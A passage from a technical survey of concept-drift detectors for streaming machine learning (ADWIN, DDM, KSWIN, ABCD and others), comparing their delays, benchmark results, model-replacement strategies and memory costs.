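STEPD and SEED also compare recent results with older ones. STEPD uses a standard statistical test for equal proportions to compare accuracy in a short recent window with accuracy before it. SEED divides the stream into blocks of fixed size and tests for differences between older and newer blocks, so it checks fewer split points than a method that can split the stream at any point.

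KSWIN (Kolmogorov–Smirnov windowing) looks for any difference in distribution, including those that leave the average unchanged. According to *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), it compares the r newest values with r values drawn at random from the older part of the window. KSWIN calculates the share of each sample that lies below each possible level, and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two samples' shares exceeds √(−ln α / r), where α is the significance level. On a stream of 0s and 1s, this gap is the difference between the two samples' error rates, so KSWIN loses its main advantage. With 30 values per sample and α = 0.01, the rates have to differ by more than 39 percentage points to raise an alarm. KSWIN also repeats the test after every new value without correcting for the number of tests.

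ABCD (Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector) is closer to ADWIN. Heyden, Fouché and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams*, designed it to monitor how accurately a model can compress and reconstruct its inputs, but it works on an error stream too. For each split it considers, it takes the observed difference ε between the two averages and calculates an upper bound on the probability of a difference that large if nothing has changed:

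2 exp( −n0(κε)² / (2(σ0² + κMε/3)) ) + 2 exp( −n1((1−κ)ε)² / (2(σ1² + (1−κ)Mε/3)) )

The older part has n0 values with variance σ0², and the newer part has n1 values with variance σ1². M is the furthest a value can be from its mean, and κ is the share of the difference assigned to the older part. ABCD raises an alarm if the bound for any split is below δ.

Heyden and colleagues set M to 0.1 in their experiments because reconstruction errors rarely come close to their theoretical maximum. On an error stream, M has to be close to 1 or the bound is invalid. ABCD also compares the lowest of the bounds for many splits with δ, without correcting δ for the number of splits. The experiments used 20 splits, so the limit on the probability of a false alarm at one time step is nearer to 20δ than to δ.

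### The same jump after a short and a long stable period

The previous section followed a jump in the error rate from 10 to 30 percent. This table gives the number of new examples each detector needs to notice that jump:

| Detector and settings | After 1,000 stable predictions | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HDDM-A, δ = 0.002 | 85 | 79 |
| DDM, drift level | 104 | 308 |
| ADWIN, δ = 0.002 | 107 | 94 |
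| ABCD, δ = 0.002 | 233 | 604 |
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 50, v = 0.005 | 294 | 260 |

The calculations assume that all observed averages equal the true rates and that no detector has reset since the start. ADWIN uses its variance-based threshold with the logarithmic correction and tests after every value. If it tested once every 32 values, the default in Menelaus and in River, another Python library, its delays would be 120 and 112. For ABCD, M is 1 and κ is the value Heyden and colleagues recommend.

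DDM and ADWIN detect the change almost equally fast after 1,000 stable predictions. At that point, DDM's stored minimum error rate is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.0095, so its drift level is 0.1285. After 104 new examples, the running error rate is 0.1188, and adding its standard deviation of 0.0097 brings it just over the drift level.

After 10,000 stable predictions, DDM takes three times as long, because it averages the new errors with all the old ones. The longer history lowers the drift level to 0.109, but it dilutes the new errors even more. For this jump, the delay is roughly three times the square root of the number of stable predictions. After a million stable predictions, DDM would need about 3,000 new examples to detect the jump, and ADWIN would need 96. ADWIN benefits from a long history because it averages old and new results separately, and a longer history makes the old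 average more precise. RDDM (Reactive Drift Detection Method) addresses DDM's weakness by discarding old results when a concept has lasted a long time.

ABCD slows down for a different reason. Its recommended κ assigns most of the difference to the smaller sample, which is usually the newer one. When the older sample is much larger, its share is so small that the first term of the bound stays high, even though the change is clear in the data.

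These figures don't measure false alarms. HDDM-A looks best in the table partly because it corrects for less. The figures also don't account for DDM's stored minimum normally coming from a moment when the error rate happened to be low.

### How to score an alarm

To measure how well detectors work, researchers need streams with known change times and a rule for deciding which alarms are correct. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) defines a detection window that opens when the drift starts and closes after a maximum delay. The first alarm in a window is a true detection, later ones in that window are repeated alarms, and alarms outside any window are false.

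Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues use a similar window in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, but for gradual drift they count the maximum delay from the end of the transition. They calculate precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of changes detected. Both measures count repeated alarms for the same change as additional correct alarms, so they also report "episode recall", which counts each change once. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

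Suppose a detector raises nine alarms before a change and three soon after it, in a stream of 100,000 predictions. Iovine and colleagues would count one true detection, two repeated alarms and nine false ones. They define the false-alarm rate as the share of non-repeated alarms that are false, which here is 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. Cerqueira and colleagues would count all three later alarms as correct, so precision is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent, and their false-alarm rate is nine per 100,000 predictions.

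*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses a third approach, which is to stop at the first alarm. This stream would then count as a false alarm, and the detector would get no credit for the change it found later. False-alarm rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

### Results with tuned settings

Cerqueira and colleagues wanted realistic data with known changes. They took seven real datasets, including electricity prices, forest cover and gas-sensor readings, and shuffled each one to remove any drift it already contained. They then introduced one change at a random point and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift. There were four types:

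- Feature filtering removes all examples in which one input is above its median.
- Feature permutation swaps the input columns around.
- Class-prior drift removes some of the examples with a particular label.
- Class swap replaces one label with another, which is real drift.

The model was a Hoeffding tree that kept learning throughout. To choose settings for each dataset, the researchers tried 30 random configurations per detector on the other six datasets and picked the one with the best F1 score. Averaged over the four types of abrupt drift, the published scores for some of the detectors are:

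| Detector | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| STEPD | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| ABCD | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| ADWIN | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| HDDM-A | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| CUSUM | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| DDM | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.04 | 0.03 |

ADWIN's recall was close to SEED's and STEPD's, but its F1 score was much lower, so the difference is mainly in precision. It did best on feature filtering, where its average rank was second to STEPD's, and on class-prior drift, where it was second to SEED's. ABCD had the lowest false-alarm rate among the more accurate detectors.

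Gradual drift was harder to detect. Between 3 and 10 percent of ADWIN's alarms were correct, depending on the type of drift. Its average recall fell to 0.24, while SEED's was 0.48. GMA, another moving-average detector, caught nearly every change, but only 5 to 8 percent of its alarms were correct, so recall alone is a poor guide.

These scores may be low partly because some of the changes hardly affect the model. Removing half of the examples doesn't necessarily make the model worse on the rest. If the error rate stays the same, a detector that monitors only the error rate should not signal a change, but the benchmark still counts a miss. No detector scored above 0.26 on feature filtering.

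### Results with default settings

Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors with their default settings on 16 streams. Some were synthetic, and others came from INSECTS, a collection of sensor recordings of insects made while the temperature changed at known times. They used a simple classifier to give every detector the same kind of error stream. It divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common label among recent examples in the same cell.

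ADWIN ranked first for the share of changes it detected and was among the fastest detectors, along with CUSUM, HDDM and SEED, but it was also among the most prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow. These results agree with the tuned benchmark on ADWIN's strengths and weaknesses, but Page-Hinkley looks far more useful here than in that benchmark.

Farran's results are much more favourable to ADWIN. He trained a neural network to predict a number, stopped training it, and monitored its errors on 10,000 synthetic streams. Each had 2,500 examples before the change and 2,500 after it. These are the results for an abrupt change, with River's default settings:

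| Detector | Changes detected | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 99.1% | 0.9% | 27 |
| HDDM-A | 94.0% | 6.0% | 60 |
| DDM | 90.8% | 9.2% | 405 |
| HDDM-W | 9.4% | 90.5% | 15 |
| EDDM | 8.7% | 91.3% | 344 |
| KSWIN | 2.9% | 97.1% | 16 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1 |

KSWIN and Page-Hinkley detected so few changes because they had almost always raised a false alarm already. When changes began in part of the input space and then spread, ADWIN still found 99.1 percent of them, while HDDM-A's share fell to 52.5 percent and DDM's to 22 percent.

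ADWIN probably succeeded partly because the network was no longer learning, so the network's errors stayed high after the change. ADWIN tests for this kind of lasting difference. In the other two benchmarks, the models could recover and the evidence of change could fade. The stable period was also short, which left little time for false alarms. If they continued at the same rate, about 97 percent of stable streams with a million examples would have at least one.

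The comparison also puts some detectors at a disadvantage. DDM, EDDM and both versions of HDDM need 0s and 1s as input, so Farran counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median error from training. This made the "error rate" about 50 percent before any change, and random variation in an error rate is greatest at 50 percent.

### Why the rankings change

Default settings don't suit every input. Page-Hinkley almost always raised a false alarm in Farran's test, but in *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting demand for cloud computing, it raised only one alarm in each of four drift scenarios, and ADWIN and DDM raised none. All three monitored the average size of the forecast errors, but *AdaptLSTM* notes that they were designed for classification errors. Thresholds meant for errors of 0 or 1 can easily be too high for a signal that varies by a few hundredths.

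Cerqueira and colleagues found that tuning improved the median F1 score of most detectors but not SEED's, and they attribute much of STEPD's success to tuning. The results of a benchmark that uses default settings therefore depend on how well the software's developers chose those settings, as well as on the detection method.

The model that produces the errors matters just as much. On one synthetic stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues combined the time between false alarms, the detection delay and the share of missed changes into a single score. When they replaced Naive Bayes with a Hoeffding tree as the model, DDM's score fell from 29.6 to 1.1, while ADWIN's fell from 10.4 to 8.8. DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 examples with Naive Bayes, but every 1,400 with the tree.

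Cerqueira and colleagues conclude from a similar test that detectors rank largely the same across different models, and that Page-Hinkley's poor results suggest "fundamental limitations". Their results don't fully support these conclusions. On electricity data with swapped labels, Page-Hinkley's F1 score was 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with OzaBoost, an online boosting method. With OzaBoost, it was level with STEPD and HDDM-A and ahead of ADWIN, which scored 0.68.

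Real signals can be harder still when neighbouring values depend on each other. In *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations*, Sun, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked for changes of person or recording session in electrical signals from forearm muscles. The detectors' input was a score for how much the signal had changed, with no labels. HDDM-A had the best F1 score, 0.41, while ADWIN's was about 0.02. STEPD, one of the two best detectors in the tuned benchmark, detected no changes correctly. The signal often varied more within one person's recording than between people, so many of the false alarms were probably responses to real but irrelevant changes.

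The fairest way to compare detectors is to tune them to the same low false alarm rate and then see which changes they still find. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) did this for four detectors that monitor the errors of an online logistic model. It used ten streams of each type, with 20,000 examples per stream and a change halfway through. In the SEA streams, the change was small. A model that never adapted was 86.7 percent accurate, compared with 92.3 percent for one retrained at the known time of the change.

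With default settings, Page-Hinkley looked better than ADWIN. It had a false-alarm rate of 13 percent and missed 5 percent of changes, while ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 18 percent and missed 60 percent of the SEA changes. DDM detected changes quickly, with delays of 21 to 660 examples, but it had a false-alarm rate of 65 percent. EDDM had a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

Oda then used separate streams without drift to find settings that gave no false alarms. With those settings, Page-Hinkley missed every SEA change and ADWIN still missed 60 percent, which reversed their earlier order. Page-Hinkley's apparent advantage had depended on a threshold low enough to cause false alarms. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting he tried.

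The samples in this test are small. ADWIN's 60 percent is six streams out of ten, and a detector that raised no false alarms in ten stable streams could still raise them in up to 26 percent of such streams, at the 95 percent confidence level. Oda also reports that DDM, EDDM and a newer method called WATCH raised false alarms on new streams of the same kind, with settings that had given none on another set.

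## What does a learner reset or replace after an alarm?

A learner can be designed to discard its whole model after an alarm, or only part of it, such as one branch of a tree or one expert in an ensemble. It can also store the old model in case it becomes useful again. Discarding only part of the model limits the harm from false alarms.

### Resetting the whole model

A full reset reduces a Hoeffding tree to a single leaf. Suppose each split needs 380 examples, the number Domingos and Hulten calculated for cases where the best attribute has a clear lead, and each test divides the data evenly. The root splits after 380 examples, its two children split after another 760, and so on, so the tree needs about 11,800 examples to regrow five levels of tests.

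A full reset is worthwhile if the whole model is wrong, but often only part of it is. If a new kind of fraud affects one payment in 20, the reset also deletes what the model learned about the other 19.

DDM's warning level makes a reset a little less disruptive because the learner stores the examples that arrive after a warning and trains the new model on them if an alarm follows. When the error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent after 1,000 stable predictions, DDM warns after 49 new examples and raises an alarm after 104. The new model therefore starts with about 55 examples, which may be enough for Naive Bayes to make rough predictions but not for a tree to choose its tests reliably.

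*New Ensemble Methods For Evolving Data Streams* (Bifet, Holmes and colleagues, 2009) compared a single Hoeffding tree with one that DDM resets. On a synthetic stream in which clusters of points moved slowly, the resets raised accuracy from 63.6 to 76.5 percent. When the clusters stayed still, both trees scored 93.6 percent. But on Poker-Hand, a dataset of playing-card hands that may contain no drift, the resets lowered accuracy from 72.1 to 61.7 percent.

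### Replacing part of a tree

The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree repairs only the branches where something has changed. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, achieve this by replacing the counts at each node of a Hoeffding tree with ADWIN windows. When a window at a node signals a change, the tree responds in three steps:

1. It starts an alternate subtree at that node, consisting of a single leaf.
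2. It trains both the old subtree and the alternate on every example that reaches the node, while the old one keeps making the predictions.
3. It swaps in the alternate once that is more accurate than the old subtree.

The comparison in the last step protects against unnecessary replacement. Virtual drift alone can change the frequencies at a node, and the old tests may still be as good as before. The alternate then has no advantage, so the old subtree stays. *Hoeffding adaptive trees for multi-label classification on data streams* (2024) describes a version for examples with several labels each, which also deletes an alternate if its error exceeds the old subtree's by a set margin, as can happen when a drift reverses.

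Detectors inside the tree can also find local changes much sooner than a detector that monitors the whole model. Suppose the new kind of fraud affects one payment in 20, all of these payments reach the same node, and the error rate there jumps from 10 to 30 percent after a million stable payments. The model's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. With ADWIN's variance-based threshold and δ = 0.002, a detector monitoring the overall error rate needs nearly 19,000 new payments to detect the change. A detector at the affected node needs only 94 payments to reach that node, which happens after about 1,900 payments in the whole stream.

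CVFDT, an earlier adaptive tree, checks at fixed intervals, by default every 10,000 examples, whether each node's test is still the best one. If not, it grows an alternate subtree for 9,000 examples and compares it with the old one on the next 1,000. A change just after a check can therefore go unrepaired for about 20,000 examples.

Bifet and Gavaldà tested both trees on a stream in which all the labels reversed at regular intervals. These are the error rates, with the best of three window sizes for CVFDT:

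| Examples between reversals | Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | CVFDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 21% | 29% |

Adding Naive Bayes classifiers at the leaves lowered the adaptive tree's error rates to 35, 24 and 14 percent. On another set of streams with smaller changes, CVFDT did about as well as the adaptive tree, but only with the right window size, which differed for each rate of change.

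ADWIN itself seems to have contributed little to these results. On the reversing stream, a version of the adaptive tree that used exponentially weighted averages had error rates within about a percentage point of the ADWIN version's. The ability to forget and to swap subtrees probably mattered more than exactly how the tree forgot.

Bifet and Gavaldà also prove a guarantee for a closely related tree, which starts an alternate at its root whenever any node starts one. If a long stable period follows an abrupt change, the tree's error rate eventually falls as it would for a new tree trained only on the new concept. The guaranteed delay before this begins is

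8/Δ² · ln(4t₀/δ)

where Δ is the jump in the error rate and t₀ the number of examples before it. For a jump from 10 to 30 percent after 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.002, this is about 3,400 examples. ADWIN usually detects such a jump much sooner.

### Replacing one expert at a time

An ensemble can discard one model and still predict with the others. ADWIN Bagging, from the 2009 paper by Bifet and colleagues, is online bagging with an ADWIN detector for each model. When any detector raises an alarm, the ensemble removes the model with the highest error rate and adds an untrained one.

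An alarm removes the expert with the highest error rate, which isn't necessarily the one whose detector raised the alarm. After an abrupt change, a newly added expert makes many mistakes at first, so the next alarm may remove it instead of an outdated one. Bifet, Holmes and colleagues, in *Improving Adaptive Bagging Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, later used Hoeffding Adaptive Trees as the experts, so that each could also repair its own branches.

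In online bagging, each expert trains on a random number of copies of each example, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Bifet, Holmes and Pfahringer (2010), in *Leveraging bagging for evolving data streams*, raised the mean to 6, so an expert skips only about one example in 400. This helps a new expert learn quickly. But if a Hoeffding tree counts the copies as separate examples, it can reach a count of 380 after only about 63 distinct examples, and its splits are then less reliable than the Hoeffding bound suggests.

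Leveraging Bagging also has one ADWIN detector per expert and resets the worst expert after an alarm. According to the documentation of scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams, the algorithm identifies the worst expert by comparing the lengths of the ADWIN windows.

The adaptive random forest replaces the tree whose own detector raised the alarm, and it starts training the replacement beforehand. In *Adaptive Random Forests for Evolving Data Stream Classification*, Gomes, Bifet and colleagues give each tree one confidence parameter for warnings and a stricter one for alarms, set to 0.0001 and 0.00001 in their standard version. After a warning, the forest starts a background tree, which trains on the same stream but doesn't vote. If an alarm follows, the background tree replaces the old one.

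As in Leveraging Bagging, each tree trains on every example about six times on average. To make the trees differ more, each new node chooses its test from a random selection of √M + 1 of the M inputs. Each tree's vote is weighted by its accuracy since its last reset.

Gomes and colleagues measured how much each of these features contributes, using forests of 100 trees on ten synthetic and five real streams:

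| Version of the forest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 85.19% |
| Looser thresholds (0.01 and 0.001) | 85.29% |
| Immediate resets, no background trees | 85.26% |
| Standard settings, equal votes | 85.15% |
| No resets, equal votes | 79.42% |

Resetting trees raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points, while background trees and weighted votes made almost no difference. Gomes and colleagues explain that a forest can tolerate the near-random predictions of a new tree as long as most of the other trees stay in place.

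Background trees may also get too little training to be useful. If a tree's error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent after 1,000 stable predictions, ADWIN's variance-based test reaches the warning threshold after 154 new examples and the alarm threshold after 194. If it tests every 32nd value, the warning comes after 184 examples and the alarm after 216, so the background tree trains on only 32 examples before it takes over. Gradual drift should give the background tree more time to train, but on the three streams with gradual drift, using background trees changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

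Streaming Random Patches, described by Gomes, Read and colleagues (2021) in *Learning from evolving data streams through ensembles of random patches*, uses the same system of warnings, background models and accuracy-weighted votes. Each expert keeps one random subset of the inputs for its whole life, whereas the forest draws a new subset at every node. An expert can therefore end up with no useful inputs. If only two of 20 inputs are useful and each expert has five, about 55 percent of the experts will have neither.

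The weighted votes limit the influence of such experts. Each background model also draws a new subset of inputs, because a drift can change which inputs are useful. An expert that kept its old subset might never learn the new concept, however often it was reset.

### Ten trees after an abrupt change

Suppose an adaptive random forest of ten trees, each with an error rate of 10 percent, has made 1,000 predictions when the correct label flips for a quarter of all inputs. The old trees now get 90 percent of that quarter wrong, so their error rate rises to 30 percent. Assume for simplicity that it stays there, that the trees err independently, and that the forest uses its standard settings and checks for drift at every 32nd value.

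For the first hundred or so new examples, usually no detector raises an alarm, and the forest misclassifies most examples in the flipped quarter. Some trees happen to make more mistakes than others, so their detectors react sooner. The forest has typically replaced two or three trees by the 152nd new example and six or seven by the 216th. It replaces the last one around the 300th.

The vote weights change more slowly. By the 216th new example, a remaining old tree has been right in 1,051 of 1,216 predictions, so its vote has a weight of 0.86, although it is now right only 70 percent of the time. If the stable period had lasted 100,000 predictions, the weight would still be 0.90. The new trees have short and probably poor records. If six of them have an average weight of 0.6, their votes total 3.6, against 3.46 for the four old trees. The forest can therefore begin to get the flipped quarter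 right after about the sixth replacement, if the new trees have learned enough to agree with one another.

In a real forest, the old trees also keep learning from every example, so some of the recovery happens without replacements. This learning lowers their error rates, which can delay the remaining alarms.

A false alarm would do little harm here, because the forest would lose one of its ten trees and the other nine would outvote the replacement while it learned.

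### Ensembles without a detector

An ensemble can also adapt by continually changing its experts' weights. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, which Kolter and Maloof published in 2007, an expert loses a fixed share of its weight each time it makes a mistake. If the share is one half, an expert that makes ten more mistakes than another ends up with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The ensemble removes experts whose weight falls too low and adds a new one when its combined prediction is wrong.

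Learn++.NSE, which Elwell and Polikar published in 2011, trains a new expert on each batch of data. It weights all the experts by their errors on past batches, with recent batches counting most. It keeps old experts, so one can regain weight if the concept it learned returns.

Like other passive methods, these ensembles don't depend on a detector, but they respond to random mistakes as well as to drift. In their 2009 experiments, Bifet and colleagues compared replacement with and without a detector. Alongside ADWIN Bagging, they tested an ensemble of ten trees with size limits. The smallest tree could have two split nodes, and each of the others could have twice as many as the one before. When a tree outgrew its limit, the ensemble replaced it with a new one. Small trees therefore started again often and followed recent data, while large ones kept a longer history. Here are the accuracies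 on synthetic streams, all with equal votes:

| Stream | No replacement | ADWIN Bagging | Size-limited trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, no drift | 95.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Clusters, slow drift | 71.1% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Clusters, fast drift | 58.2% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Rotating boundary | 81.8% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Three abrupt changes | 85.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On all four drifting streams, the size-limited trees came within a percentage point of ADWIN Bagging without a drift detector. This supports Read and Žliobaitė's argument that much of a detector's benefit comes from frequent replacement. The detector helped mainly on the stable stream, where constantly replacing trees did more than three percentage points worse.

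### When an old concept returns

Most of these methods delete what they replace, so if an old concept comes back, the learner has to learn it again from new labels. Researchers have therefore tried storing old models. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods choose a stored model with statistical tests or train a second model to recognise when each stored model applies.

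Wu and colleagues store labelled examples instead. Their method, MICE (Mixture of In-Context Experts), uses a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many datasets to make predictions from tables. Along with the rows it has to classify, the network receives up to 1,000 labelled rows, called its context, to guide its predictions. Changing the context changes the predictions while the network's parameters stay frozen, so each stored set of labelled rows can serve as an expert.

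A simple way to use such a network on a stream is to give it the 1,000 most recent rows as context. Wu and colleagues tested this on streams in which concepts alternated in blocks of 2,000 rows, so by the time a concept returned, the window held none of its rows. Accuracy in the first 500 rows after a return was between 17 and 51 percent, compared with at least 99 percent when the context held stored rows from the right concept. Resetting the context whenever DDM raised an alarm gave 81 to 88 percent, so a reset avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

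MICE works on batches of 100 rows, whose labels arrive one batch late. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It tests whether the error rate has risen. The threshold has the same formula as HDDM-A's, with δ = 0.001, but MICE compares only the last one, two or three batches with up to five batches before them.
2. If there is a change, it closes the current segment of the stream and stores it if it has at least 300 rows. In stable periods, it closes a segment after 500 rows.
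3. It checks whether an existing expert could replace the new segment. The network classifies the segment's rows twice, once with the expert's stored rows as context and once with rows from the segment itself. If the stored rows cause at most two percentage points more errors, MICE merges the segment into that expert. Otherwise, the segment becomes a new expert. MICE keeps at most 12 of them.
4. It combines the predictions of the stored experts with those from windows of the last 100, 300 and 1,000 rows.

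The weight of expert k in the last step is

w_k ∝ exp(−10 ℓ_k)

where ℓ_k is the expert's average log-loss on the latest labelled batch. Log-loss is a penalty that grows as an expert assigns a lower probability to the correct label. An expert whose loss is lower by 0.5 gets 148 times as much weight as its rival, so the right stored expert can take over one batch after its concept returns. If the losses differ by only 0.01, the better expert gets just 11 percent more weight. A slower second layer mixes the result with the prediction from the 1,000-row window, which limits the damage if the stored experts mislead.

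The change test can find only large changes. Even with three new batches and five old ones, the error rate has to rise by 13.6 percentage points. In the main experiments, three concepts took turns, and they assigned different labels to the same clusters of points. These changes were generally large enough to detect. MICE detected 570 of the 576, each in the batch where it happened or the next one.

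MICE was more accurate than resetting on 70 of 72 such streams, by an average of 2.85 percentage points. The average gain was 5.17 points when each concept lasted 500 rows and 1.48 points when it lasted 2,000. On another 72 streams, MICE was more accurate every time, by an average of 2.69 points.

The gain depends on how slowly the network relearns a concept. Wu and colleagues derive a formula for this, which assumes that stored experts contain only one concept and that the best expert leads clearly on every batch. Apart from a small term for the first batch, the average gain over a block of J batches is

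(1/J) · Σ [a(stored) − a(100j)]₊, summed over j = 1 to J − 1

Here a(stored) is the accuracy with the stored rows, and a(100j) is the accuracy after relearning from 100j new rows, up to the limit of 1,000. The + means that negative differences count as zero.

Suppose a learner has 90 percent accuracy with the stored rows, while relearning from new rows gives 60, 70, 78, 84, 88 and 90 percent after one to six batches of 100 rows. In a block of 500 rows, the differences are 30, 20, 12 and 6 points, so the average gain from the stored rows over the five batches is 68/5 = 13.6 points. In a block of 2,000 rows, the differences total 70 points, but the average gain over the 20 batches is only 3.5 points because relearning catches up early in the block. If relearning reached 90 percent after the first batch, the gain would be zero.

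The experiments follow this pattern. The network could learn a concept with five clusters from 50 rows, but needed more than 1,000 rows for one with 100 clusters. In one set of streams with fixed-length segments, MICE's largest gain over resetting was 8.5 points, for 100 clusters and short blocks. On 30 streams from standard generators, whose concepts take about 200 rows to learn, the gain was 0.1 points. A benchmark built from these generators can therefore make memory look useless, even though it would help with harder concepts.

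The rows stored for each expert also have to come mostly from one concept. In one test, Wu and colleagues ignored the detector and cut the stream every 500 rows. When the cuts matched the changes of concept, storing experts gained 3.09 points over resetting. When the changes came 200 rows into the segments, storing experts lost 3.67 points relative to resetting, because many experts contained contradictory examples. Cutting at detected changes recovered 6.55 points. The detector helped here mainly by placing the boundaries correctly, which the usual measures of false and missed alarms don't assess directly.

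Merging similar segments mainly saves resources. MICE with detected changes needed a third as many experts as a version that stored every segment separately, and it was 0.11 points more accurate.

### Adding trained experts

*Dynamic TMoE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to a mixture-of-experts neural network that forecasts time series. A router sends each stretch of the series to the few experts that suit it best, and the method trains these experts instead of storing examples.

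Dynamic TMoE's detector compares a recent window of the series with an older one. It measures the distance between their distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that can detect changes in shape as well as in the average. The detector declares a drift when this distance exceeds the mean of recent distances by a chosen number of standard deviations. The threshold therefore adjusts to the normal variation in the series, but it has no fixed false-alarm probability like ADWIN's δ.

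After an alarm, the system examines the model's forecast errors to find out what the model is missing. If the errors form a straight line, it adds an expert designed for trends; it has other types for repeating cycles and rapid fluctuations. It then freezes the existing experts so they keep what they have learned, and trains only the new expert and the router's final layer, using data from both windows. If the router hardly uses an expert for several monitoring periods in a row, the system removes it.

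For recurring drift, Dynamic TMoE stores the router's internal state at each alarm. When a similar state occurs later, the router blends the stored state with the current one, so it can return more quickly to an earlier combination of experts. The archive contains only router states, so it can't restore an expert that the system has removed. MICE stores the evidence itself, at least until its storage is full.

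Zhu and colleagues report that Dynamic TMoE's squared forecast errors were on average 10.4 percent lower than those of competing models on nine benchmarks. But the model adds and removes experts only during training, so a new kind of drift that appears once it is in use won't trigger another expert until someone trains it again.

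## What do detection and replacement cost in memory and processing time?

The plain form of ADWIN stores every value in its window and tests every split each time a new value arrives. Running totals make each test quick, but a window of a million values has 999,999 splits. On a stable stream, processing the first million values would require about 500 billion comparisons.

Storing the window adds little processing time. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) timed a program that keeps the last W results to calculate evaluation scores. The time per example didn't grow as W rose from 100 to 100,000, and it was only 10 to 30 percent longer than for a running average, which stores no window. But memory use grew in proportion to W and was about five times what the numbers themselves needed, because Python adds overhead to every object it stores.

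Bifet and Gavaldà's 2007 paper therefore includes a second version, ADWIN2, which summarises the window in buckets and tests only the splits between them. Software libraries now call this version ADWIN.

### Buckets that double in size

ADWIN2 keeps its window as an exponential histogram, a list of buckets that get larger towards the old end. In a stream of 0s and 1s, each bucket covers a run of consecutive values and records how many values it covers and how many of them are 1s. The number of 1s is always a power of two, and at most M buckets can have the same number. When M + 1 buckets have the same number, the algorithm merges the two oldest of them into one bucket with twice as many 1s.

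Bifet and Gavaldà give an example with M = 2 and a window of 14 values, 10101011011111. If another 1 arrives, the buckets change like this:

| Step | Buckets, oldest first | 1s in each bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1010101, 101, 11, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Add the new 1 | 1010101, 101, 11, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| First merge | 1010101, 101, 11, 11, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Second merge | 1010101, 10111, 11, 1 | 4, 4, 2, 1 |

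The new value makes three buckets with a single 1, so the two oldest merge. This leaves three buckets with two 1s, so the two oldest of those merge too. The window now covers one more value with one fewer bucket. The counts remain exact after these merges, and also after a cut, because ADWIN drops whole buckets.

Most software uses a slightly different version that works for any numbers. The number of values in each bucket is a power of two, and the bucket stores their sum and variance, which ADWIN's second threshold needs. M defaults to 5 in Menelaus and in *ADWINConfig*, which holds the ADWIN settings in Frouros, another Python library. With M = 5, a window of 1,000 values has 35 buckets, a window of a million has 76, and a window of 100 million has 108.

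### The bounds

Because bucket sizes double, about log₂(W/M) different sizes are enough to cover W values, with at most M buckets of each size. Memory use is therefore O(M log(W/M)). If a bucket takes 16 bytes, a window of a million values needs 1.2 kilobytes. Storing every value would take 8 megabytes at 8 bytes per value, or 125 kilobytes at one bit per value.

ADWIN's processing time per value is O(log W) on average and O(log² W) at worst. Merging buckets adds little, because each new value creates one bucket and each merge removes one, so there can't be more than one merge per value on average. Testing all the borders between buckets takes O(log W) time. When ADWIN detects a change, it drops the oldest bucket and tests the remaining borders again. The worst case occurs when a large change makes it repeat this for nearly every bucket. This can't happen often, because the window has to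 grow again before there are many buckets to drop.

On the stable stream of a million values, the buckets reduce the number of comparisons from 500 billion to about 70 million.

### What ADWIN misses by testing fewer splits

Bifet's slides use the example's 15 values to show why ADWIN tests every split. The two averages differ most if the window is split after the ninth value. After the second merge, the only borders are after the seventh, twelfth and fourteenth values, so ADWIN2 can no longer test that split.

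The loss is limited because the buckets are small at the recent end, where a new change first appears. With M = 5, some border always excludes all the values from before the change and at most about a fifth of the values since. ADWIN therefore needs at most roughly a quarter more new values to gather the same evidence. A higher M brings the borders closer together but requires more memory and more tests.

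The usual delay is shorter than that. In the earlier example, where the error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent, the variance-based test needed 107 new examples when it could use every split. The nearest borders are eight values on either side of the change, and with only these available, ADWIN detects the change after 113 examples.

Buckets also make cuts coarser. In this example, the four oldest buckets cover 128 values each, so ADWIN has to drop at least 128 values whenever it cuts the window.

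### Testing only every 32nd value

ADWIN can also save time by testing for change less often while still adding every value to the histogram. Frouros, River and Menelaus test once every 32 values by default, which reduces the 70 million comparisons to about 2 million.

Waiting for the next test delays detection by up to 31 examples, or 15.5 on average. For large changes, *The Blind Spot Paradox* puts the average total delay at about 23 examples, so most of it is this wait. The wait matters less for smaller changes, such as the jump from 10 to 30 percent, where it extends the delay from 113 examples to 120.

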